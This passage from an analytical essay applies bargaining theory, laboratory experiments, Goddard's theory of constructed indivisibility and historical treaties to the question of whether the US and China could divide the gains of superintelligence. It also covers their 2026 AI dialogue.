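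The two states could not solve the problem by drawing lots for the right to build superintelligence. In Powell's lottery over territory, only the loser has a reason to break the agreement. In a lottery over superintelligence, the loser could race or attack while the winner was still building, and the winner could break its promises once it had finished, so each side would need a guarantee from the other.

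### Leaders who gain from winning

So far each state has been a single actor. Powell also considers a country with two rival factions, in which victory abroad helps the ruling faction stay in power. That faction may reject a deal that is good for the country. Suppose that, to prevent a revolt, it must give the other faction a tenth of whatever the country has, and it keeps the rest. It has a 50 percent chance of staying in power under a peace deal and an 80 percent chance after a victory.

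With p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, the country as a whole would accept any share above 0.48. Its leaders would insist on at least 0.71, because peace makes them more likely to end up as the faction with a tenth. The other country will not concede more than 0.68, so the two go to war. The opposition at home could prevent this by promising to look after the leaders if they lost power, but nothing would force it to keep that promise either. Fearon remarks that domestic politics often makes an issue indivisible in effect. This indivisibility can therefore also be a commitment problem, between factions of one country. Leaders who expected superintelligence to secure their own position at home would have the same reason to refuse to share it.

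### Lotteries in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the two parts of the argument, because an experimenter can enforce the result of a lottery or leave the players free to ignore it. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) enforced it in *Parity Promotes Peace*. In their experiment, 180 students competed in pairs for a prize of 100 francs, a laboratory currency, that only one of the two could win. Both players bought tickets for a draw with francs they could not get back, and this spending was the cost of conflict. The stronger player got 1.5 times as many tickets per franc as the weaker one in balanced pairs and four times as many in unbalanced pairs. In half of the sessions, the two could avoid the contest by agreeing to a fair coin flip, and a computer then awarded the prize to the winner.

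In theory, fighting is worth 36 francs to the stronger player and 16 to the weaker in a balanced pair, so both should prefer a coin flip worth 50. In an unbalanced pair, fighting is worth 64 and 4, so the stronger player should refuse the coin flip. The predicted rates of fighting were 0 and 100 percent, but balanced pairs fought in 40 percent of rounds and unbalanced pairs in 63 percent. Both kinds of pair still kept more of the prize when they could flip a coin. Balanced pairs kept an average of 75.8 francs with that option and 44.9 without it, and unbalanced pairs kept 76.1 and 54.8.

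The fair coin gave the stronger player in an unbalanced pair too small a chance of winning to be worth accepting over a fight. A coin weighted to give that player a chance between 64 and 96 percent would have been better for both players than fighting, and Kimbrough and colleagues point out that some such coin exists for any costly conflict. This is Powell's lottery, but the experiment did not offer a weighted coin, so it did not test whether people would use one.

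Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, took the enforcement away. Their 198 participants each played 30 rounds with the same partner, and partners were equally strong. Either player could reject the coin's result and start the contest. Fighting is worth 25 francs to each player in theory, and a player who accepts a lost coin flip gets nothing, so no loser should ever accept. Many did:

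| Type of coin flip | Pairs that used the coin | Losers who accepted the result | Rounds without conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory and free | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| Optional and free | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Optional, 5 francs each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

Pairs that paid for the coin were the most likely to abide by its result. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that the fee deterred players who did not intend to keep their word, and that paying it showed the other player some good faith. But the fee also deterred so many pairs that conflict was most common when there was one. A treaty with demanding entry requirements might likewise have reliable members but too few of them.

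These results show that people can keep an agreement to settle an indivisible prize by chance, even without enforcement. They are weaker evidence about a contest for permanent dominance. The prize in the second experiment was worth one dollar, and a player who accepted a loss could hope to win the next flip and have the partner accept that result. The loser of an AI race might have no later round in which the winner could reciprocate.

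### Sacred land and long time horizons

Other scholars still treat indivisibility as a cause of war in its own right. Powell cites Monica Toft, who explains ethnic violence by the indivisibility of territory, and Stacie Goddard and Ron Hassner, who study how a territory comes to seem indivisible. He answers all three with the lottery. How good that answer is depends on whether the parties can treat a lottery as harmless in itself.

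A people that regards a place as its sacred homeland may find it shameful to draw lots for the place. In the running example, the first side gains 0.12 by drawing lots instead of fighting. If the shame outweighs that gain, it prefers war. Kimbrough and colleagues state the same condition for their coin, which both players prefer only if each loses less by using it than by the fighting it avoids. If the shame is great enough, there is no agreement that both sides prefer to war, even with a perfect enforcer. Toft's kind of explanation then survives Powell's argument, but it now depends on what people will accept rather than on the physical nature of the good.

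A very valuable prize causes a milder version of the problem. If the cost of fighting is fixed, the range of lotteries that both sides would accept shrinks as the prize grows, just as the bargaining range does. Two governments are unlikely to agree on the odds of an AI race closely enough to find a lottery in that range.

Long time horizons affect the bargain differently. A nation or a religious community may expect to exist for ever and care about distant generations as much as about the living, so that w is close to 1. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, the second side fights if Δ is greater than 0.85/w − 0.6. This limit is 0.25 when w is 1, about 0.29 when w is 0.95 and about 0.34 when w is 0.9. When w is 0.85 the limit reaches 0.4, and no shift is large enough to cause a war, because the first side's chance cannot rise by more than 0.4 from 0.6. Patience therefore helps to cause wars in this model,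 but only when the rising side cannot credibly promise a fair division. If it could bind itself to one, a patient rival would have no more reason to fight than an impatient one. Powell's argument is a better reply to this part of the objection than to the part about sacred land.

Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* argues that patience can make cooperation harder as well as easier. In its model, states first bargain over a deal and then have to enforce it. A state that expects to live under a deal for a long time has more reason to keep it, but also more reason to hold out for better terms before signing. Earlier scholars of cooperation had usually emphasized the benefits of patience, arguing that states which care about the future keep their agreements so as not to lose the gains from them.

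## The view that indivisibility is constructed by those who bargain

Powell says that even when a prize is called indivisible, the two sides can always draw lots for it. The political scientist Stacie Goddard argues that when the two sides in a territorial dispute come to find every division unacceptable, the cause is how their leaders argued for the territory, not anything about the land itself. The leaders usually don't intend this result. If AI works the same way, the United States and China could be competing for something they can still divide today, and could lose the chance to divide it because of what their leaders keep telling their supporters.

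### How a claim becomes impossible to share

In Goddard's *Uncommon Ground* (2006), the process begins with a leader who needs support. Anyone who claims a territory has to justify the claim, and several justifications may be available, such as history, religion, security or the wishes of the inhabitants. The leader picks the one that seems likely to bring the most advantage in the negotiations.

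Any justification a leader gives for claiming territory appeals to some groups and puts off others. If it also appeals to people on the other side, it creates ties between the two coalitions, and each can recognise that the other has a legitimate claim even while disputing it. If it appeals only to the leader's own supporters, they will expect the leader to stick to it. Accepting part of the rival's claim then means giving up the argument that holds the coalition together. When both leaders are in this position, their claims are incompatible, and the territory appears indivisible to everyone involved.

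Each leader chooses tactically, but neither plans the result. This separates Goddard's theory from two others, which she criticises in *Constructing Indivisibility* (2009). She writes that rational-choice theorists assume indivisibility away by reducing it to something else in the bargaining process, as Powell does when he calls it a commitment problem. They miss the possibility that it is socially real even if it is not objectively real. She argues that scholars who trace indivisibility to ethnic and religious attachments make it look too inevitable. Leaders can use identity for political ends, so identity alone cannot determine whether people will divide a territory.

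The bargaining model can include Goddard's mechanism. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.2 again, fighting is worth 0.48 to the first side and 0.32 to the second. Suppose that both leaders have told their followers that accepting less than the whole would be a betrayal, and that each would lose support worth 0.12 of the prize by signing any division. The first leader now needs 0.60 and the second 0.44. These add up to 1.04, more than the whole prize, so the leaders cannot agree, although the land is as easy to divide as before. If each would lose only 0.05, their demands add up to 0.90 and a deal is possible. In general, a division fails when the leaders' combined losses exceed d.

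The shame of drawing lots for sacred land has the same effect in the model. But a people may have regarded a place as sacred for centuries, whereas on Goddard's account leaders can create the penalty themselves during a dispute. So they could avoid creating it if they noticed in time.

### Ulster and Jerusalem

Goddard applies the theory to Ulster, the northern province of Ireland, where politicians competed for support over Ireland's right to rule itself. She argues that their arguments made Ulster indivisible, and that this was not inevitable. Such arguments could exclude each other. A nationalist who held that the Irish were one nation with a right to the whole island could not recognize Ulster's mainly Protestant unionists as a separate people, and a unionist who held that Ulster was as British as England could not recognize the nationalists as one either. Either would have had to abandon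 their principle to give up even one county.

Britain divided Ireland in 1921, but the dispute continued. In *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)* (2009), Goddard lists a war in 1919–21, a civil war in 1922–23, a border campaign that began in 1956 and almost 25 years of the Troubles. The violence killed 3,624 people and injured 40,000. Partitioning a territory therefore does not ensure that both sides accept the division.

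The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 kept Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom for as long as a majority there wanted to stay. Its people could be British, Irish or both, and unionists and nationalists would govern together. Nationalists could keep working for a united Ireland and unionists could keep opposing it, without either having to treat the other's aim as illegitimate. Goddard wrote in 2009 that confidence in a permanent peace was growing, despite continuing incidents.

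In her account, Jerusalem had become indivisible in a similar way, as politicians narrowed the range of positions their supporters would regard as legitimate. This happened even though Israel and Jordan had each held part of the city from 1948 to 1967. After 1998 the two cases diverged. Israeli-Palestinian peace talks collapsed in 2000, and the second intifada began that September. Goddard cites estimates that attacks had since killed 1,129 Israelis and 4,406 Palestinians.

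These cases show that a territory can become divisible while the land stays the same. They are weaker evidence that a change in the arguments caused this. By 1998 both sides in Northern Ireland had fought for decades without winning, and the British and Irish governments backed the settlement. Powell's theory would explain the settlement by the role of those governments, which made it harder for either side to break its promises.

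The geographer Stuart Elden, in *Thinking territory politically* (2010), praises Goddard's case studies but doubts that her main claim is very surprising. Apart from hard-line politicians, he struggles to think of anyone who believes that territory is indivisible by nature. He also objects that she says little about what "Jerusalem" covers, which could be the old city, its suburbs or a much wider area. Where people draw a boundary affects who has a say. Leaving Northern Ireland's future to its own people, for example, means accepting the 1921 border, which some parties regard as part of the problem.

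But a vague boundary can also help. Elden notes that Goddard herself mentions ambiguity about what counts as Jerusalem as a possible part of a solution, since two sides that define the city differently might both be able to say they had kept it. The boundaries of "AI" and "superintelligence" are much vaguer than those of any city.

### When talk of a race creates one

Writers on AI often describe the prize as something rivals cannot share. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one of them, Hunter Ash, who argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is not a model for AGI. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but in his view building AGI and using it are the same act. He argues that if a rival built it in secret and kept it under control, nobody could retaliate. "Winner takes all," he writes, "and there is no pause button." He would think differently only if the chance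 of catastrophe were well above 50 percent.

The essay rejects Ash's conclusion even though its model shares his assumption that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent it from being built. In that model, restraint can still be the better choice if the risk of losing control is above the 10 percent threshold in the earlier example. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put that risk at 10 percent or more. People who agree that the winner takes everything can therefore still disagree about whether a race is unavoidable.

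Leaders' statements about the race make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, but they can in a trust dilemma, because they change what each side expects of the other. In the earlier example with a moderately bad loss, a state would hold back only if it saw more than a 44 percent chance that its rival would too. Suppose that officials in both countries put the chance at 60 percent and hold back. If a year of speeches about winning lowers their estimates to 40 percent, both countries will race even though AI is no more powerful than before, and each will then be right to fear that the other is racing.

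With the 80 percent threshold for a much worse loss, both countries would have raced at 60 percent, before anyone gave a speech. Talk can therefore start a race only if expectations are near the threshold and the risk of losing control, which doesn't depend on how anyone describes it, is large enough to make the game a trust dilemma.

The audience also matters in Goddard's theory. The essay cites a Pew survey of February 2026 in which 63 percent of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. An American president who agreed to slow down might lose less support among voters than among AI companies, their investors and officials who work on China. But this is an inference from a general question about the speed of AI, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still object to letting China catch up.

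### How the two governments describe the stakes

American officials describe AI mainly as a field that the United States leads and must keep leading. In a speech at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called his country the proud world leader in "superintelligence", his preferred name for AI in general. He said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said that its bad elements needed careful watching.

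Chinese leaders more often describe AI as something for countries to share. At the 2025 APEC summit, President Xi Jinping proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would set rules and make AI a public good for all countries, as the Greek news site Liberal.gr reported in *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»*. In September 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, he told Trump that the two countries competed in AI but had even greater opportunities to cooperate, and should not erect barriers against each other (Sputnik, *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits*, 2026).

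In Goddard's terms, Xi's argument leaves room for an American claim, while Trump's leaves room for trade and safety talks but not for an equal. Her theory would therefore predict more trouble from the American side. A simpler explanation is that each government says what suits its position. The country ahead gains from protecting its lead, and the one behind gains from shared technology and an end to export controls. The "barriers" Xi objects to presumably include American controls on chips.

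Governments can also say different things to foreigners than to people at home. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July 2026, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to China's new AI partnerships with 28 other countries. Goddard's mechanism works through a leader's supporters, so this domestic commentary may reveal more about China's room to compromise than Xi's speeches abroad do.

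### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry then confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on it (South China Morning Post, 2026). This was to be the first AI dialogue between them under Trump's administration (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Negotiators from the two countries discussed AI in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington.

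Before the visit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He added that China wanted the same. Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control.

During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They announced the talks under different names. The White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry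 replied only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Vagueness helped here because each government could announce the agreement in its own words. It would not help with a limit on the most capable AI systems, because inspectors would need a single definition of what the limit covered.

The incident channel raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in October that one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.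 He said the United States was ahead, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. His explanation depends on the state of the competition, not on how either government talks about it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims for the dialogue with China in a speech in New York on 10 November, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He had earlier suggested they might also discuss how to respond to AI agents that nobody could control, and how to keep non-state groups from getting cyber and biological weapons. But he warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about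 their differences.

Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for what the Chinese side calls a relationship of "strategic stability". Xi again asked for more coordination on AI safety risks. Trump said afterwards that both men favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Americký prezident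 Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he presented this as a major achievement of the trip. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included it, and Udinmwen's (2026) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government had explained how it would work. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor VOA's mentions a separate session of the dialogue.

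In early December, shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year, Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said that the United States was not seeking the "strangulation of China". It insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific but was open to some kind of deal. The two countries' armed forces were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Progress had been slow because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

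### What they will and will not bargain over

By December 2026, the two governments had taken these positions:

| Matter | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI incidents | Agreed, details open | Agreed, details open |
| Humans in major military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi calls for human control of AI in general |
| Advanced chips | Licensed sales up to a fixed level | Opposes the controls but buys few of the chips on offer |
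| The American lead in AI | To be kept | Wants cooperation without barriers |
| International rules | Rejected by Trump | Wants the United Nations at the centre |

The two governments bargain over accidents and misuse, which could hurt both of them, but the United States refuses to bargain over who leads. This is roughly what all the theories discussed so far would predict. Someone who thinks the winner takes everything would expect states to cooperate only where they give up no advantage. Powell would expect them to avoid promises that nobody could enforce. Goddard would expect an American president who has promised his supporters leadership to find it hard to share it.

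Chips are a partial exception. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was the most advanced that China could buy under licence. The United States has therefore chosen how advanced a chip it will let China buy, and does not treat every advanced chip as part of an indivisible lead. Bessent also said that Chinese orders were scarce because China was building its own chip industry. A buyer that expects the seller to cut it off later has reason to build its own industry, whatever either government says about sharing.

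### Whether the words or the facts come first

The obvious objection to applying Goddard's theory to AI is that the prize may really be decisive. If q is close to 1 and dominance would last, a leader who says that the winner takes everything is right, and one who talks about sharing could mislead the country into losing. The comparison with Ulster would also fail, because controlling the province could not have given any party dominance over the world.

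But nobody knows q. A leader who says second place is worth nothing is guessing, and so is one who says there will be plenty for everyone. Since nobody can check either statement, leaders can choose the one their supporters prefer. Rhetoric therefore has more influence than it would if the stakes were known. Alarm can still be reasonable, since a state may sensibly take precautions against permanent domination whether q is 0.3 or 0.9.

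The timing of changes in leaders' positions would help show whether they construct the indivisibility of the stakes or respond to a material fact. If they construct it, their positions should harden after a particular argument gains supporters, even when the technology has not changed. If it is a material fact, their positions should follow events such as a sudden acceleration in AI research. It would also be informative if China overtook the United States. If the two governments then swapped arguments, with Chinese officials talking about leadership and American officials about shared benefits, their words would probably be following their interests. But the United States and China differ in both position and language, so it would be better to compare countries that are similarly far behind but describe AI differently.

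Private negotiations could reveal more than speeches. A government that secretly explores a division it rules out in public is probably worried about its supporters, while one that also rejects the division in private probably believes the stakes are as high as it claims. Researchers could also run an experiment that offers officials or voters the same division under two descriptions, such as "sharing superintelligence" and "selling access to computing services". If many more people accept it under the second description, at least part of the indivisibility comes from how the division is described.

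The events of 2026 do not fit a simple version of either explanation. In the weeks before the September summit the two governments mostly spoke warmly of each other, but the reality was harsher, as Rao (2026) observed in *Top US and China trade officials hold talks*. The same happened in November, when the United States tightened its chip rules days before a friendly meeting. Friendly language evidently did not keep either government from acting as a rival, so softer rhetoric alone would probably not get them to divide the stakes. Yet the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that officials in Beijing blamed the new chip rules on divisions within Trump's administration. If they were right, the American position hardened because of a struggle among officials in Washington, which is closer to Goddard's account than to the idea that they had learned something new about what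 AI could do.

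## The view that uncertainty about the winner makes a division attractive

Two governments that each fear losing everything may both be willing to trade their chance at the whole prize for a guaranteed part of it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in March 2026 that some deals of this kind are possible only while neither side knows who will win. A state that knows it will dominate the others has no risk of losing to insure against. On this view, all-or-nothing stakes give both sides a reason to agree on a division, provided they do so early.

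### A guaranteed share in place of a gamble

In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. One of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and finish with 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Forethought models this value as the base-10 logarithm of resources, so 10,000 units have a value of 4 and 1 unit has a value of 0.

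If the United States wins with probability p, the race is worth 4p on average to the United States and 4(1 − p) to China. Each side's certainty equivalent, meaning the guaranteed amount that it values exactly as much as this gamble, is therefore:

- United States: 10⁴ᵖ units
- China: 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾ units

When p = 0.5, both certainty equivalents are 10², or 100 units. Each government would rather have 101 units for certain than an even chance of 10,000. After each receives its 100, the remaining 9,800 units are the deal surplus. Any split that gives each side between 1 and 99 percent is better for both than racing. An even split would give each 5,000 units, fifty times its certainty equivalent.

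The surplus shrinks as one side becomes the clear favourite:

| p | US certainty equivalent | Chinese certainty equivalent | Deal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.8 | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides prefer an even split to racing when p, the probability that the United States wins, is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, the favourite would rather race than accept half. At p = 0.99, both sides would still prefer some divisions to racing, but the United States would require at least 91 percent of the resources, while China would accept as little as 0.01 percent.

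In Powell's model, the gain from a deal equals the damage d it avoids, whatever p is. In Forethought's example, the race destroys nothing, so the whole gain comes from avoiding risk and is largest when the outcome is most uncertain.

### Why waiting shrinks the surplus

Forethought also proves that the two governments should expect the surplus to fall if they wait, whatever the odds are today. On average they must expect no change in their estimate of p, because if they expected next year's to be higher, they would already have raised today's. But the surplus falls faster and faster as p moves away from 0.5, so a move towards 0.5 adds less to the surplus than an equal move away subtracts.

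Suppose that p is 0.8 today and that news over the next year is equally likely to move it to 0.7 or 0.9. The surplus is 8,409 now. It will rise to 9,353 if the race becomes closer and fall to 6,016 if the United States pulls further ahead, for an average of 7,685. Waiting may turn out well, but the two sides together should expect to lose about 700 units if they wait.

Forethought finds that the trailing side has the most to gain from settling early. Suppose the United States and China always split the surplus equally after each has received its certainty equivalent. If they settle now, the United States gets 5,789 units and China, the trailing side, gets 4,211. If they wait a year, China will get either 4,692 or 3,011, a gamble it values at 3,759. The United States will get either 5,308 or 6,989, which it values at 6,091. China therefore loses 452 by waiting, and the United States gains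 301.

The United States would prefer to wait, but China can offer enough to persuade it to settle now. If China gives up an extra 400 units to settle today, both countries do better than they would by waiting. Forethought concludes that the two should settle early even when one is well ahead. But such an offer would require China to admit that it was behind.

Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants the United States to negotiate only once it is clearly going to win. In this model, the two sides have least to gain from a deal at that point. The United States would get better terms by waiting, but it would first run the risk that China pulled ahead instead.

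### Four assumptions behind the result

The calculation assumes that one side is certain to become dominant, and that both sides agree on p, are risk-averse and will keep the deal.

If it is possible that nobody will become dominant, racing is less frightening and a deal is worth less. In another of Forethought's examples, two parties will end up with 100 units and 25 units, and each is equally likely to get the larger amount. They value resources by their square root, so they are less averse to risk than the two powers above. Each values its gamble at 56.25 units, and sharing equally would give each 62.5. The surplus from sharing is a tenth of the total, compared with 98 percent in the contest for dominance at even odds. A low q therefore weakens the argument, but the parties still gain from sharing as long as they dislike risk.

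Disagreement about p matters less here than in the earlier bargaining example, where estimates of 90 and 70 percent were enough to prevent a deal with d = 0.2 and no aversion to risk. If each government gave itself a 90 percent chance of winning, each would demand 3,981 of the 10,000 units, so they could agree on a division. Two equally confident governments would fail to agree only if each put its chance of winning above about 92 percent.

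The surplus from a division therefore comes mostly from aversion to risk. If two governments valued every unit of resources equally and had even odds of winning, each would demand about half, leaving no surplus. How leaders would actually value such a prize is much less certain than the exact figures imply.

Of the four assumptions, Forethought most doubts that the deal will hold. It considers power-sharing between major powers the most promising kind of early deal but also the hardest to achieve, because of the commitment problem. Settling early solves only part of that problem. If the two sides sign and then learn that p has risen to 0.99, the news comes too late to prevent the agreement, but the leader may no longer need to honour it. Forethought is still more hopeful than not that AI itself could make such promises enforceable.

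### The argument from abundance

An older argument for sharing is based on the size of the gains. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argued that if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources, fighting over them would begin to look silly, because cooperation would be a safer way for everyone to become much better off. He called a future "Paretotopian" if almost everyone is better off than today and almost nobody is worse off.

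His 2024 essay of the same title compares a small expansion of resources with a very large one. Suppose that two states each hold half of all resources, and that both again value resources by their logarithm. If the total grows by 50 percent, a state that keeps its half ends up with 1.5 times as much as before, and one that seizes 90 percent ends up with 2.7 times as much, so its gain in value is more than twice as large. If the total grows a thousandfold, the multiples are 1,000 and 1,800, and the gain in value from seizing 90 percent is only about 9 percent larger.

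If we measure a state's gain by the logarithm of its resources, having 90 percent instead of half is worth the same in both cases. But the state has more to lose by trying for 90 percent after the larger expansion, so abundance makes it more cautious even if it is just as greedy as before. If a failed attempt would leave it with no more than it started with, the attempt is worthwhile after the small expansion when the chance of failure is below 59 percent. After the thousandfold expansion, that chance has to be below 8 percent.

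Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue from both abundance and uncertainty about the winner. Nobody is sure when advanced AI will arrive, who will build it, or where. Most people gain less from each additional dollar as they become richer, so they would generally benefit from an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the gains. Bostrom and his co-authors think the same is plausibly true of power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none.

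They also point out how little a very rich world would need to give away. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of its output could pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. In a more extreme case, it might hardly matter whether a super-rich state gave away 0.1 percent or 10 percent of its income, as long as it gave something. They call a guarantee of at least this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

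Such generosity would reduce the need for a deal. If the winner in Forethought's example gave the loser 1 percent of the resources without any agreement, each side's certainty equivalent at even odds would rise from 100 to about 1,000, and the surplus would fall from 9,800 to about 8,000. But the loser would have no guarantee that the winner's goodwill would continue.

Neither version of the argument fully addresses the fear of being dominated. Drexler acknowledges that abundance cannot give everyone some of the things people want, such as higher status than others, and he considers the desire for power over others a remaining problem. The comparison with controlling ten lives is about ordinary people, and those who reach the top of a government may want power much more than most. If leaders value dominance for its own sake, they have less reason to share a richer world than these calculations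 imply.

### The veil of uncertainty

The idea that ignorance makes agreement easier is much older than the debate about AI. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan replaced this thought experiment with a realistic situation, in which people choosing a general and long-lasting rule know who they are but cannot foresee how it will affect them decades later. Self-interest then leads them towards a rule they could accept in many different positions. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) traces this "veil of uncertainty" to Brennan and Buchanan's 1985 book and applies it to institutions such as alliances and treaties.

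The political scientist Oran Young drew on Rawls, and on Brennan and Buchanan, in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), which examines why states succeed in creating institutions for some shared problems but fail for others that seem similar. His answer is a model of "institutional bargaining". *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1995) describes this as a process in which states look for terms they can all accept while they have imperfect information about what they could gain. Because they don't know exactly what there is to divide, they have reason to look for arrangements that benefit everyone as well as to bargain over shares.

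This differs from Forethought's model, in which both sides know exactly what the winner and loser will get and are unsure only of who will win. Two governments negotiating over superintelligence would be unsure both of who will win and of what the prize is. The first uncertainty encourages them to insure each other, while the second can make them less stubborn about the division but can also make them afraid to sign. Levy and his co-authors find that some agreements don't depend on uncertainty and are better explained as deals between states that know fairly clearly what each option would bring.

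### The Treaty of Tordesillas

In 1494 Castile and Portugal divided lands that neither had yet found. Columbus had returned the year before from his first voyage for Castile, and Portugal claimed his discoveries under an earlier treaty. Pope Alexander VI drew a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde Islands and granted Castile what lay beyond it. King John II of Portugal objected, and at Tordesillas the two crowns moved the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal would get new discoveries east of the line, and Castile would get those to the west.

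Neither side knew what it was getting. They did not know that an unfamiliar continent lay across the Atlantic or how large the Earth was, and no navigator could measure longitude accurately at sea. They planned a joint expedition to determine where the line fell, but it never sailed. Six years after the agreement, a Portuguese fleet reached Brazil, part of which lay on Portugal's side, and Portugal kept it.

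The treaty helped prevent a war over the Atlantic, but it did not define where the line ran on the far side of the globe. This became important in 1521, when ships from Magellan's Spanish expedition reached the Moluccas, the source of valuable spices. Both crowns now knew what was at stake, and a conference of their experts in 1524 failed to decide whose half the islands were in. Portugal settled the matter in 1529 by paying Spain 350,000 ducats for its claim. Spain later colonised the Philippines, on Portugal's side of the new line, and Portuguese settlers in Brazil moved far west of the old one. In 1750 the two crowns abandoned the Tordesillas line and based their South American borders mainly on who already occupied the land.

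This history fits the theory fairly well. The two rivals found it easier to divide unknown lands than islands whose value they knew, although they settled the second division with a payment. But Portugal may have known more than Spain at the first division. Some historians suspect that Portuguese sailors already knew of land in the western Atlantic, which would explain why John II wanted the line moved. The crowns were also not competing for permanent dominance over each other. Either could commit minor violations, as both later did, without destroying the other.

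The treaty also neither bound nor protected those who had not signed it. France, England and the Dutch Republic ignored the division, and the people living in the lands it divided had no say. Forethought's basic case for early deals is that they make all parties better off and hurt nobody else. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to share the world's future resources would need to be checked for harm to everyone outside it.

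### The Antarctic Treaty

The twelve states that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 left the continent undivided. Seven of them claimed parts of it, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own. The treaty did not require any state to give up a claim or accept another's, but it barred them from making new claims or using their activities on the continent to strengthen old ones. It also banned military bases and weapons tests there and allowed the signatories' observers to inspect any station at any time.

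The states that signed the Antarctic Treaty did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. Forethought notes that this was partly why they provided for a review after 30 years, and suggests that the provision may have made the treaty possible. When the 30 years were up in 1991, no party asked for the review. The parties had by then tried to agree on rules for mining, but Australia and France had refused to accept the resulting convention. In 1991 the parties banned mining instead, and any state with a vote under the treaty can request a review of that ban from 2048.

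The freeze has held for more than six decades. Argentina and Britain continued to observe it when they went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Levy and his co-authors report that several agreements between East and West were similarly durable. The rules for managing disputes over Berlin and for protecting the Baltic Sea, for example, survived the sharp decline in relations between 1979 and 1984.

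Antarctica is thus the more encouraging of the two cases. It suggests that rivals can postpone a division when they do not know what they would be dividing. But the rivals in Antarctica have had little temptation to cheat. Mining under the ice would have been extremely expensive, no state could have used the continent to dominate the others, and inspectors had only a few isolated stations to visit. A state close to superintelligence could have far more to gain from breaking an agreement and might be able to hide its work.

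A deal that depends on nobody knowing who will win an AI race may also have to be reached much faster than the agreement on Antarctica. Levy and his co-authors give Antarctica as one example of a problem on which states needed two decades or more to agree.

### Agreeing before understanding the terms

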